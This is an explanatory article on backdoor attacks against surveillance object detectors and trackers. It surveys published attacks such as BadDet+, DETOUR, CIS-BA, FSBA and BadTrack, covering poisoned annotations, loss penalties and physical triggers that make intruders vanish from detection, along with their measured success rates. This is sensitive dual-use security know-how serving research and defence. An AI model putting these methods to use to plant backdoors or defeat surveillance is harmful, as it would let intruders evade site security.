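# Backdoor attacks on real-time surveillance and video detection systems

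## How automated video surveillance works and what a backdoor is

Automated video surveillance uses trained models to find people, vehicles and events in live camera footage, follow them from frame to frame, and raise alarms. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in such a model while it is being developed. The model works normally until a chosen trigger (a pattern, an object or an event) appears in view, and then it makes the error the attacker planned, such as failing to report a person. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstration of backdoors in neural networks to 2017. Most of the work it reviews concerns models that give one label to one picture. A surveillance system also has to track what it detects and decide when to raise an alarm, so whether a backdoor in one component causes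 a missed alarm depends on the other components.

Sites use these systems because there are more camera feeds than people can watch attentively. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, put the number of installed cameras worldwide above one billion and describe control rooms where one operator watches dozens of streams and loses concentration fairly quickly. They built a system that runs on a single laptop's graphics processor and looks for faces, number plates, weapons, fire and violent behaviour. They published enough of its design for a reader to trace how it processes a frame.

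### From camera to alarm

Suppose a camera overlooks a yard that should be empty at night, and a person walks across. The camera's sensor turns light into frames, usually 25 or 30 a second. An encoder in the camera compresses them, mostly by storing what has changed between neighbouring frames and discarding fine detail, and sends the result over the network. A decoder at the other end rebuilds the frames. In *Towards Intelligent Traffic Signaling in Dhaka City* (2025), a traffic-camera project, worker threads decode each camera's stream and put the frames in a buffer for the next stage. When a buffer fills in Dumitru and Spînu's system, the input queue drops incoming frames, so some moments in the yard would never reach a model.

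Many systems also skip frames on purpose, because finding objects takes far longer than decoding. *CoDecide* (2026) measured about 40 milliseconds a frame for finding objects and 0.7 to 4.2 milliseconds for decoding. The frame selector in an older design, *SurveilEdge* (Wang, Yang and Zhao, 2020), for example, compares the pixels of frames taken at intervals of, say, one second. It cuts out the regions that changed and discards those that are very small or oddly proportioned. A small model near the camera classifies the remaining regions. If its confidence in a classification is intermediate, a larger model in a cloud data centre classifies the region again.

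The detector takes one frame, usually shrunk to a fixed size, and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors examine many positions at once. The one in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) uses three grids totalling 8,400 cells, and several neighbouring cells can each produce a box around the same person.

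Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. NMS deletes the lower-scoring box if the IoU exceeds a set threshold. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8 among well-known trackers. A low threshold removes more duplicates but can also delete the box around one of two people standing close together. Some recent detectors do not use NMS, including YOLOv10, which Dumitru and Spînu use to detect fire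 and smoke.

The tracker links the remaining boxes over time into tracks, each with an identity number. ONVIF, an industry body that sets interface standards for network cameras, calls the output of the analytics stage a scene description. According to documentation from the camera maker Axis, this description lists all tracked objects and their state for each video frame.

Alarm rules use only that list, not the pixels, so a person without a box cannot trigger them. The rules in Axis' *Solution overview*, the manual for an analytics application that runs on the company's devices, include ones for an object moving inside an area, crossing a line, or staying in an area too long.

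Most systems put a further filter between the rule and the operator, because single frames are noisy. Dumitru and Spînu's system accepts a fire, a weapon or a fight as an event only after it has persisted over several frames. Their fire and smoke detector alone raised a false alarm in 13 of 25 harmless clips, but in only one with the confirmation step. The step also caused the system to miss one fire in 24 clips. These samples are small, though the size of the drop explains why designers like the method. However, an attacker can prevent an alarm by suppressing only enough detections to break up the run. After confirmation, the system merges repeated alarms about the same subject and sends one, with the annotated picture, to a human operator, who decides what to do. In *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring*, a language model writes the text of the alert, and the system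 silently drops events when that model's queue is full.

### Following one object and following everyone

In single-object tracking, an operator or a program marks one target in one frame, and the tracker searches each later frame for the region that best resembles it. Multi-object tracking instead follows every person or vehicle the detector finds. When a single-object tracker fails, it tends to drift off its target. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that in multi-object systems, a missed detection can suppress an alarm, while a corrupted tracker can swap identities or maintain a false track.

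Tracking-by-detection is the common design for following everyone. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) puts its popularity down to modularity, since engineers can improve the detector and the linking step separately. The basic version that Yang and colleagues describe goes through these steps for every frame:

1. It predicts where each existing track should now be. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, does this on the assumption of constant velocity. If a box was centred at pixel 400 and has been moving 6 pixels a frame, the prediction is 406.
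2. It computes the IoU between every predicted box and every new detection, and an assignment algorithm picks the set of pairs with the best total overlap. Pairs that overlap too little do not count. Established tracks get first choice of the detections.
3. It corrects each matched track with the position of its new box.
4. It opens a provisional track for each confident detection that is left over. The track becomes established after a minimum number of frames, which keeps brief false detections out.
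5. It carries unmatched tracks forward on prediction alone for a set number of frames and then drops them. Some trackers, including the one in *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), can suspend a track instead of deleting it.

More elaborate trackers also compare appearance, which helps when paths cross. The limit in step 5 matters a good deal for attacks because a tracker can make up for a short detector failure, but a failure that outlasts the limit affects the alarm rule. If the limit is 30 frames and the camera runs at 30 frames a second, a person who passes behind a van for half a second keeps the same identity number. A person who goes undetected for two seconds gets a new number, and a rule about staying too long restarts its timer.

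### What a backdoor is

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, and training sets those numbers from labelled examples. Write *f* for a clean model and *g* for its backdoored counterpart, *x* for an ordinary frame, and *T(x)* for the same frame with the trigger in it. A backdoor then means two things together:

- *g(x)* ≈ *f(x)* on ordinary input
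- *g(T(x))* = the output the attacker chose

Guo and colleagues say an attacker must meet the same two requirements: the backdoored model must be nearly as accurate as a clean model on ordinary test data, and it must be highly likely to make the planned error when the trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds that, in practice, the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will notice that something is wrong.

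Ordinary training can create a backdoor because it adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total error over all the examples. If a few examples pair the trigger with the attacker's answer, the model reaches the lowest total error by learning both the ordinary task and the planted association. The association is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a reviewer has no suspicious line of code to find.

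Four kinds of attack could let a person cross the yard without raising an alarm. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the detector before the site installs it, and the intruder crosses with the trigger in view. The picture is genuine, but the detector draws no box around the intruder while still detecting everyone else. In an adversarial attack, nobody has tampered with the detector or its training. The intruder wears or carries something designed to exploit errors that ordinary models make. If the attacker tampers with the video feed instead, the intruder needs no special object. The attacker covers the camera or substitutes old footage of an empty yard, and the detector correctly reports nobody in the pictures it receives. Hidden remote access is an undocumented way into the camera or recorder, which an attacker could use to switch off the alarm rule while the detector still draws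 a box around the intruder.

A backdoor differs from the other attacks in that replacing the detector with a clean one removes it. The replacement does not fix a tampered feed or close off remote access, and an adversarial attack may well work on the new model too. Existing safeguards are similarly specific. Bosch cameras, for example, offer an alarm for suspected tampering with the video source, but this does not address a model that makes errors on genuine video. One incident can still involve more than one type of attack, since an intruder with remote access might replace the model file with a backdoored one. News reports add to the confusion by using "backdoor" to mean hidden remote access.

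### Where a backdoor can enter

Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in their taxonomy that requires the attacker to influence both the model's training and, later, the input it receives in use. At a surveillance site, influencing the input can be as simple as walking into a camera's view. Influencing the training is harder and can be done in different ways.

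- Collected or labelled data. The attacker controls some of the training images and perhaps their labels, but has no hand in the training itself. In the clean-label variant, which Guo and colleagues treat separately, the attacker supplies images and the developer's own staff label them.
- Outsourced training. Here the trainer is the attacker and controls everything: the data, the labels, the training procedure and the finished weights. The customer can only examine the result.
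- Downloaded pretrained weights. The attacker controls a published model file, either as its author or by altering it on the way to the user. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe backdoors in general-purpose image models that carry over into the specialised models developers build from them.
- Hardware. The attacker must be able to change the memory that holds the weights, for instance from another program running on the same machine. Abbasi and colleagues cite work in which altering a single bit was enough. Such a change leaves no trace in the training data.

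Source code belongs on the list as well, because someone who can alter a training library can shape every model that it trains.

Dumitru and Spînu's system shows how ordinary these dependencies are, although nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it. Most of its modules reuse pretrained models unchanged. Its weapon detector was trained on 14,336 images merged from two public datasets. The developers gathered about 4,800 candidate web addresses for examples of vandalism, mostly by searching YouTube, and narrowed them down by hand to 614 clips. A manual check like this is much less likely to catch a correctly labelled clip that contains a trigger than a clip with the wrong label. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over someone else's training process.

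### How researchers measure a backdoor

Clean performance is how well the model works with no trigger present. For detectors the usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a model for finding objects and penalises false boxes. Take a test set containing four people. The detector returns five boxes which, in falling order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong; one person gets no box. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, stands at 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 as the correct boxes come up. Average precision adds these values, counts zero for the missed person and divides by four:

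(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

A detector that scores an average precision of 0.81 on vehicles and 0.69 on a second class has a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.75 over the two. A predicted box counts as correct when it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. For mAP@0.5, the overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), must be at least 0.5. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of physical triggers, also reports a stricter version that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

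The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the intended error occurs. Papers differ on what counts as a case. *CIS-BA* counts frames, while *BadDet+* (2026) counts objects, with a separate test image for each object that carries the trigger. This choice can greatly change the ASR. For example, if ten videos of 100 frames each show a person with the trigger crossing the yard, and the detector misses the person in 90 frames of each video, the ASR over frames is 90%. The ASR over whole videos also depends on the alarm rule, which might require three detections in a row. If the ten detections in each video are consecutive, the alarm sounds every time and the ASR over videos is zero. If no two detections are consecutive, the alarm never sounds and the ASR over videos is 100%.

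ASR also needs a comparison with untriggered footage, because every detector misses some people even without a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), every test that aimed to make objects disappear gave the maximum ASR of 1.0. A model that has stopped finding that kind of object, with or without the trigger, can get the same score. *CIS-BA* therefore also reports a false trigger rate, which is the share of frames without the trigger in which the error still occurs.

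### Why acceptance testing misses it

A buyer normally checks a detector on labelled footage, and perhaps has somebody walk across the yard to see whether the alarm sounds. Both tests measure *g(x)*, which the attacker has made look normal. Testing on more footage hardly helps. If something resembling the trigger appeared by chance in one frame out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 frames would have roughly a one in ten chance of including it, and the result would be a single missed person among the ordinary misses that installers expect. Axis' manual, for example, warns of errors from insects on the lens, human-size animals, and headlights in heavy rain.

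Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning meant to make a model generally worse usually shows up in standard performance figures. A backdoored detector can score well on the same figures and still fail almost completely when the trigger appears. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a collection of backdoored detectors that all had an mAP above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. The researchers discarded attacks that fell short of these thresholds, so the collection shows that such models exist but not how often an attempt succeeds.

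A backdoor usually lowers a detector's accuracy on clean inputs slightly. Clean mAP fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points across the six combinations of detector and dataset in *AnywhereDoor* (2025), and *DETOUR* (2026) reported average drops of 4 to 5% for three older attack methods. A developer who had trained a clean version of the same model might notice a gap of that size, but a buyer seldom has a clean version to compare. In one *AnywhereDoor* case, the clean detector scored 55.9 and the backdoored one 53.1. A customer who receives only the backdoored model sees the 53.1, which could just as well come from a slightly worse training run.

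## Experiments on still images: backdoors in object detectors

Most experiments on backdoored detectors use still photographs. Researchers train a detector on altered data, then compare its output on the same test pictures with and without the trigger edited in. The method requires few resources, and it isolates the trigger's effect because nothing else differs between the two sets. It comes from research on image classifiers, which give each picture a single label, so a backdoor can change only that label.

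Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because they output a list of varying length, in which every object has its own box and label. *AnywhereDoor* found that methods borrowed from classifiers could not handle so many possible outputs. To hide one person, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box around that person, since any box that keeps a high enough confidence score leaves the person on the list. The detector must still report everyone else. The trigger's position also matters. According to *DETOUR*, different parts of the network process the same trigger depending on whether it is in a corner or the middle of the picture, so a detector can learn to respond to it in one position but not the other.

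### The four aims in BadDet

Chan, Dong and colleagues defined four attack aims in *BadDet* (2022), which *BadDet+* credits with introducing backdoor attacks on object detection. Each aim changes the list of boxes in a different way, and each would cause a different error in the yard from the previous section.

- Object generation adds a box where there is no object. The list contains a person although the yard is empty, and the alarm sounds. An attacker who repeats this often enough may get the guards to ignore that camera.
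- Region misclassification changes the label of one object, the one that carries the trigger. The intruder still has a box, but its label is "dog", and a rule that looks for people does not apply.
- Global misclassification changes the label of every object in the picture. One trigger could turn a whole group of intruders into dogs, or a row of parked cars into people.
- Object disappearance removes the box. No rule of any kind can then apply to the intruder.

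Disappearance is the most serious of these for a site that relies on alarms, because a relabelled intruder would still trigger a rule for any moving object, and an operator might notice the wrong label. Later papers distinguish targeted disappearance, which removes objects of one class, from untargeted disappearance, which removes objects of any class.

### How altered labels create the error

A detector learns from annotations, the boxes and labels that people have added to the training images. Suppose someone deletes the annotation of every person who carries the trigger and leaves the rest unchanged. Training then penalizes the detector for drawing a box around such a person, just as it would for drawing one around empty ground, but it also penalizes the detector for missing people without the trigger. The detector can reduce both kinds of error only by learning to treat the trigger as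 evidence that nobody is there.

To make a detector invent objects, the attacker adds a box to the annotation where the picture shows only the trigger, and training penalizes the detector for leaving it out. Attacks do not always need false annotations. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) edited only the images, so that the detector learned to associate the trigger with background.

The backdoor hardly affects detection in ordinary pictures, and *BadDet+* gives a simplified analysis of why. Suppose the detector's score for "person" is the sum of contributions from features of the picture, and the detector draws a box when the total is positive. A person's outline and clothing contribute +3. Training on the altered annotations gives the trigger a contribution of −6. With the trigger present, the total is −3, so the detector draws no box. Without it, the total is still +3, because an absent feature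 contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

The analysis assumes that the trigger's features do not overlap with those of ordinary objects, which is only roughly true of a real network. In an experiment in *DETOUR*, the trigger was too faint for the detector to pick out, so the model linked the altered labels to ordinary features of the pictures. Its accuracy in labelling objects in clean pictures fell to between 40 and 60%, while a model with a clearly visible trigger stayed above 90%. A backdoor therefore does little harm to clean performance only if the network can tell the trigger apart from everything else.

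### Whether poisoning is enough

The attacks described so far need only altered training data. Dunnett and colleagues, who wrote *BadDet+*, tested how well such poison-only attacks work and compared them with an attack that also controls the training loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. They used COCO, a public collection of about 118,000 training photographs with 80 kinds of everyday object, and three detectors of different design: FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO. (FCOS and Faster R-CNN rely on NMS, while DINO is a more recent transformer-based design.)

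Their own attack adds a penalty to the loss whenever a box closely fits an object with the trigger and still gives it its true label with high confidence. The penalty pushes that label's score down. Ordinary training then moves the detector towards "background" if the aim is disappearance, or towards the attacker's label if the aim is misclassification.

The difference was large for disappearance. When the researchers only deleted the annotations of triggered objects, 35% of triggered objects disappeared with FCOS and 40% with Faster R-CNN. With the added penalty, 97% and 98% did. Poisoning more of the training data could not close the gap without severely damaging performance on clean images. According to the paper, a detector examines a huge number of positions, most of them background, so deleting the annotations of a few people adds too few background examples to have much influence on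 the total error.

DINO is an exception. Deleting annotations made 97% of triggered objects disappear, but clean mAP also dropped from 50.4 to 38.0, which a developer would surely notice. On a second dataset, of traffic signs, the same method made 94% disappear, and clean mAP fell only from 59.3 to 56.3. *BadDet+* links DINO's behaviour to its training, which assigns exactly one prediction to each object. The altered annotation therefore has its full effect on that prediction, whereas FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread the correction over several overlapping predictions.

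Relabelling also succeeded without control of training in one case. On YOLOv5, a widely used fast detector, plain relabelling of the traffic signs reached 97%, against 92% for the version with the penalty. The paper's conclusion that disappearance is "consistently unreliable" without control of training is therefore too broad. Its figures support the narrower conclusion that success depends heavily on the victim's choice of detector only when the attacker can poison the data but not control training. A developer who trains in-house on outside data thus faces a less predictable threat than one who downloads finished weights.

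### How the measure changes the result

Part of the gap between *BadDet+* and earlier papers comes from different ways of counting success. Attacks that relabel an object usually count as successful if the detector reports the attacker's label. But a detector can draw two boxes around the same object, one with the false label and one with the true label. In the yard, the list would then contain a dog and a person in the same place, and the alarm would still sound.

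Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their real label. They retested the relabelling attack from *BadDet* on FCOS and found an ASR of 99% over objects but a true detection rate of 76%. At most 24% of the objects had lost their real label, so an alarm rule for that label would have failed far less often than one would expect from the ASR. With the added penalty, the ASR was again 99%, but the true detection rate fell to 3%.

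Studies of disappearance attacks have a similar problem when they measure success by how far mAP falls on triggered pictures, because mAP can also fall when the detector adds false boxes. Suppose a picture contains one person, and the detector draws 19 false boxes with higher confidence than the correct one. The correct box ranks twentieth, where precision is 1/20, so average precision is 0.05 even though the detector still found the person.

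*BadDet+* repeated a disappearance attack that Luo and colleagues published in 2023. On FCOS, only 29% of the objects in triggered pictures disappeared, even though mAP fell to 4.9, which looks like almost complete failure. On Faster R-CNN, 44% disappeared and mAP fell to 3.8. Many of the remaining objects had duplicate or spurious boxes beside them.

The size and position of the trigger in the test pictures also affect the ASR. The image-only attack by Cheng and colleagues made 62% of objects disappear on Faster R-CNN when every trigger had the same size in pixels, but 38% when the trigger's size varied with the object's, as it does when people stand at different distances from a camera. On YOLOv5 and the traffic signs, the attack by Luo and colleagues had an ASR of 65% with the trigger at fixed positions and 23% at random ones.

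### Disabling detection across the whole scene

The attacks described so far mostly affect the object that carries the trigger or the area around it. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) try to disable the detector for the entire picture, wherever the trigger appears. Their attacker controls the whole training process and leaves the labels unchanged. Training rewards the detector for being right on clean pictures and wrong on triggered ones, and an algorithm balances the two goals.

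The attack has two versions. Sponge makes the detector report objects everywhere, flooding the output with false boxes, while Blinding makes it treat everything as background. The researchers tested both versions on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using the COCO dataset and the older, smaller VOC dataset.

On COCO, a clean Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 37.4. Adding the trigger to the test pictures reduced this clean model's mAP to 33.2, because the trigger disturbs the picture. The model backdoored with Sponge had an mAP of 0.4 on triggered pictures and 35.8 on clean ones, while the model backdoored with Blinding had 6.6 and 36.0. An older object-generation attack reduced mAP on triggered pictures less, to 17.0, because its false boxes appeared only near the trigger.

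These are mAP figures, so the objection from *BadDet+* applies to them. We cannot tell from the Sponge result whether real people lost their boxes, and some may well have kept them among the false ones. At a guarded site, the attack would probably cause many false alarms rather than suppress real ones. Zhang and colleagues take the Blinding result to mean that the detector missed most objects. This is plausible because the attack suppresses boxes instead of adding them, but a count of missed objects would have been better evidence.

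Sponge also slows the detector, because NMS has to compare all the extra boxes. YOLOv5's processing time per image rose from 6.3 to 137.5 milliseconds on the same graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame.

### Triggers from several viewpoints

An attacker who walks through a camera's view cannot control the trigger's apparent size, its position in the frame or which side faces the lens. *DETOUR* (April 2026) addresses this by using an everyday object as the trigger and training the detector on pictures of it taken from several sides, at varying sizes and positions. The attacker is a model provider with full control of training. All the tests use DETR, a transformer-based detector that does not need NMS.

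When the trigger appeared at its usual position, the method had no advantage over a plain patch. Its ASR was 94.2%, against 94.4% for the patch, averaged over six aims (targeted and untargeted versions of relabelling, disappearance and generation). The researchers then moved the trigger across the whole picture in regular steps and averaged the results. The new method succeeded in 91.4% of cases and the patch in 20.5%. An attack that does well in a test at a single position can therefore fail most of the time for someone who is walking.

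These averages are hard to interpret because the paper defines ASR in two ways. In one passage it is a share of objects, but in the detailed definitions it is a share of pictures, and a relabelling attack succeeds on a picture if a single object in it gets a wrong label. If ten pictures contain ten objects each and the detector mislabels one object in every picture, the ASR is 100% over pictures and 10% over objects. The criterion for disappearance is stricter, since every object of the chosen kind in a picture has to vanish. The disappearance results are therefore more convincing. At the usual position, the ASR is 97.7% for all objects and 99.8% for one class, and across positions it is 90.6% and 99.4%.

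There is also some doubt about the data, because the paper gives COCO as its dataset but its results use VOC class names such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike". The paper presents the attack as practical in the real world, but the researchers pasted the trigger object into photographs rather than filming it.

*DETOUR*'s overview also classifies earlier work by capability, and lists *Twin Trigger Generative Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) as an untargeted disappearance attack that does not work at arbitrary positions.

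### Relations between objects as triggers

*CIS-BA* (December 2025) uses a spatial relation between two ordinary objects as the trigger, rather than a particular object or pattern. For example, the trigger could be an item held in a certain position relative to a person. Neither object has any effect alone. The attacker needs only enough access to change annotations, which a dishonest labelling contractor would have. Photographs in COCO already show the relation, so the attacker doesn't have to edit or add images.

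Zhao and colleagues trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the altered annotations, and clean mAP@0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points. They then looked inside YOLOv3, which processes the picture on several grids. The grid with larger cells responded to the relation, but the one with the smallest cells did not, probably because each small cell draws on too little of the picture to include both objects.

They measured the ASR on nine filmed videos, an exception among the studies in this section. The relabelling and disappearance attacks succeeded in 98.8 to 99.7% of frames on average when the relation stayed constant, and in 95.4 to 98.0% when it varied. The backdoor also triggered in some frames where the two objects were close to the required relation but not in it. The rate of these false triggers was usually below 2%, but reached 11% for relabelling in one video with YOLOv8. At that rate, users might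 find the backdoor by accident.

These results seem to contradict *BadDet+*, since a poison-only attack made people disappear almost every time. But *CIS-BA* used different detectors from *BadDet+*, and its training examples were natural photographs in which the relation already appeared at many sizes and positions. It also tested only one relation, on about 17,000 frames, or less than five minutes of film. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these amount to far fewer than 17,000 independent trials. The study shows that a poison-only disappearance attack can work on filmed people, but it provides much weaker evidence of how often one would.

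In *Phantom*, Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) also use interactions between objects as triggers, but their attack exploits NMS. If a wrong box gets the highest score when two objects interact, NMS can delete the right one. The researchers report wrong labels, misplaced boxes, detections of nonexistent objects and missed objects across various detectors and datasets, and say that the attack also works in physical environments. The abstract gives no figures for these claims, so the table below omits the study.

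### The results side by side

The table includes the poison-only disappearance attack that *BadDet+* used for comparison. The figures for *BadDet+* and Zhang and colleagues use the stricter, averaged mAP, and the other two rows use mAP@0.5.

| Study and aim | Dataset and detectors | Attacker's access | Result with trigger | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadDet+*: disappearance by deleted annotations | COCO; FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO | Training data only | ASR over objects: 35%, 40%, 97% | mAP 39.2 → 37.3; 37.0 → 36.6; 50.4 → 38.0 |
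| *BadDet+*: disappearance with added penalty | Same | Data and training loss | ASR over objects: 97%, 98%, 98% | mAP 39.2 → 38.0; 37.0 → 36.1; 50.4 → 44.4 |
| *BadDet+*: relabelling with added penalty | Same | Data and training loss | ASR over objects: 99%, 99%, 97% | mAP 39.2 → 38.2; 37.0 → 36.2; 50.4 → 44.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: false boxes everywhere | COCO, VOC; YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | Whole training process | No ASR; mAP 0.4 to 3.6 | mAP down 0.8 to 2.3 points |
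| Zhang and colleagues: no boxes anywhere | Same | Whole training process | No ASR; mAP 6.6 to 13.5 | mAP down 1.2 to 2.6 points |
| *DETOUR*: six aims | COCO, according to the paper; DETR | Whole training process | ASR 94.2% at usual position, 91.4% across positions; unit unclear | mAP@0.5 down 0.1 to 2.2 points for five aims, 7.8 for one |
| *CIS-BA*: relabelling or disappearance | COCO for training, nine videos for ASR; YOLOv3, YOLOv8 | Annotations only | ASR over frames: 95.4 to 99.7% | mAP@0.5 down at most 0.9 points |

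The success rates measure different things under different conditions, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The figures for clean images are easier to compare, and most show a loss of under three points. DINO is the clearest exception, losing about six points on COCO even with the added penalty.

### From edited pictures to live video

Experiments on edited images provide good evidence that a trained detector can contain a backdoor and still perform almost normally when the trigger is absent. They are weaker evidence about what happens in front of a camera, where light, distance and viewing angle change the trigger's appearance.

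*BadDet+* measured part of this loss. The researchers trained detectors on pictures of traffic signs with the trigger edited in, then tested them on photographs of signs with a real trigger on them. With fixed trigger positions in training, the ASR for disappearance fell from 94% to 60% on FCOS and from 93% to 66% on YOLOv5. The drop on DINO was smaller, from 98% to 85%. Zhang and colleagues filmed printed patterns from a range of angles and found that the patterns activated the backdoor in only 27 to 52% of frames on average, although the same kinds of pattern had worked well on edited pictures. Experiments that use clothing as a trigger face the same difficulties when the wearer moves.

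Compression, which every network camera applies, seems to matter less. *BadDet+* applied increasingly strong JPEG compression to triggered images and found no level that substantially reduced the ASR without badly damaging clean performance. Video compression may have a different effect because it also works across frames.

Tests on photographs also don't show how a detector's misses are distributed over time. Suppose a detector misses an intruder carrying the trigger in 97% of frames, and the alarm needs three consecutive detections. If the detections in the other 3% of frames are scattered at random, the chance that any given three consecutive frames all contain one is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. Over ten seconds at 30 frames a second, the chance that the alarm sounds is less than 1%. But the alarm does sound if the nine detections expected in that time are consecutive, for instance because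 the intruder turns and the trigger faces away from the camera for a third of a second.

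## Experiments on recorded video: backdoors in trackers and video models

Many video models use their results from earlier frames to interpret the current one, so an error can continue after its cause is gone. A single-object tracker, for example, searches for its target near the target's last reported position. If the tracker drifts from a person to a parked van, it searches around the van in the next frame, and the person may already be outside the search area. Tests on separate photographs cannot reveal such errors.

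The trigger can vary in time too. It may appear for a moment or stay in view throughout, and an attacker who can edit the video may spread it over many frames as faint changes. Models that label whole clips usually process only a sample of the frames, so they can miss a brief trigger. If a ten-second clip has 300 frames and the model takes every tenth, a trigger in a single frame has a 10% chance of being sampled, while one that lasts ten frames in a row, a third of a second, is certain to be. Models often crop the frames as well. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Look, Listen, and Attack* that cropping can remove a trigger near the edge of the picture.

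Researchers study these effects on public collections of recorded video, and they nearly always edit the trigger into the frames.

### How a single-object tracker finds its target

Backdoor research on tracking began with Siamese trackers, a common kind of single-object tracker named for its two identical network branches. One branch processes the template, a crop of the target from the frame in which an operator or a program marks it. The other processes the search region, a larger crop from each new frame, centred on the target's last reported position.

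The network turns both pictures into features, lists of numbers that summarise their appearance. It compares the lists and scores every candidate position in the search region. The tracker moves its box to the highest-scoring position and adjusts the box's size. In most of these trackers, the template stays the same for the rest of the video.

A tracker must follow any object a user marks, including kinds of object absent from its training data. An attacker therefore cannot simply tie the trigger to a wrong label, as with a classifier, and must disrupt the tracker's comparison between the template and the search region.

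### Separating the features: FSBA

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, first tried a method close to the attacks on classifiers. In training pictures with the trigger, they swapped the labels of the candidate positions, marking the target as background and the background as target. This worked on SiamFC, the oldest of their three trackers, but hardly at all on SiamFC++, because pictures with and without the trigger still had almost the same features there. The trigger therefore barely affected the tracker's comparison.

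Their own attack, FSBA, changes the features directly. The attacker controls the whole training process and alternates between two goals. One is ordinary: reduce the tracking error on clean video. The other is to increase the distance between the features of a picture and those of the same picture with the trigger. Write *b* for the part of the network that computes features, *x* for a search region, *z* for a template, *T* for the step that adds the trigger, and *d* for the distance between two lists of features. Training then makes this sum as large as possible:

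*d(b(x), b(T(x))) + d(b(z), b(T(z)))*

A template with the trigger no longer resembles the clean target, so almost any candidate may score highest. Li and colleagues saw backdoored trackers jump to another object or enlarge or shrink the bounding box. In some videos the tracker lost the target and later returned to it, probably because the target happened to move back under the box.

The researchers also checked whether the distance was really responsible. In a series of SiamFC models, the distance between the features rose from 0.4 to 8.5, and precision with the trigger present fell from 72% to 11%. (Precision measures how well a tracker locates the centre of its target.)

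The usual overall score for trackers is the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the average IoU between the predicted and true boxes, as a percentage. On OTB100, a set of 100 videos, the backdoored SiamFC++ had an AUC of 62.7 without the trigger and 18.8 when the trigger appeared in the first frame only. A clean SiamFC++ scored 59.8 on the same triggered videos, so the trigger had little effect without the backdoor. Li and colleagues also filmed a small demonstration with a printed trigger.

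A trigger in the first frame alone can be enough because that frame supplies the template. A spoiled template affects every later comparison, even if the trigger never appears again. In the main tests, the trigger was always present in the first frame, so they do not show what a brief trigger would do halfway through a video. For the intruder in the yard, the trigger would have to be in view when somebody marks them, at a moment the intruder does not choose.

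FSBA also noticeably worsened one tracker's performance on clean video. The clean AUC of SiamRPN++ dropped from 67.4 to 54.2 on GOT10K, a collection of short videos, and from 48.8 to 38.4 on LaSOT, whose videos average about 2,500 frames.

### Poisoning alone: BadTrack

An attacker who can only supply training data cannot add a second goal to the training. *BadTrack*, a 2023 paper by Huang, Yu and colleagues, showed that a tracker's ordinary training can plant the backdoor anyway. During training, the software divides each picture into positive examples, which show the target, and negative examples, which show the background. BadTrack alters some of the videos so that the trigger appears almost only in negative examples. The tracker learns to treat the trigger as a sign of background, so when the trigger later appears on a target, the tracker looks for the target elsewhere.

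One version of the attack also shifts the box in the annotation, while a clean-label version leaves every annotation correct. Someone checking the data would probably look at the marked target, but in the clean-label version there is nothing wrong with the target or its box.

Huang and colleagues tested two trackers, SiamRPN++ and the more recent OSTrack, which uses a transformer to process the template and search region together. The table shows their results on LaSOT beside those for FSBA.

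| Attack and tracker | Clean tracker, no trigger | Backdoored tracker, no trigger | Backdoored tracker, with trigger | Frames with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA, SiamFC | 33.2 | 31.4 | 10.8 | First only |
| FSBA, SiamRPN++ | 48.8 | 38.4 | 7.4 | First only |
| FSBA, SiamFC++ | 51.4 | 49.3 | 16.4 | First only |
| BadTrack with shifted boxes, SiamRPN++ | 47.9 | 46.9 | 7.2 | All except the first |
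| BadTrack with correct boxes, SiamRPN++ | 47.9 | 49.3 | 19.5 | All except the first |
| BadTrack with shifted boxes, OSTrack | 68.1 | 68.1 | 67.8 | All except the first |
| BadTrack with correct boxes, OSTrack | 68.1 | 68.9 | 17.5 | All except the first |
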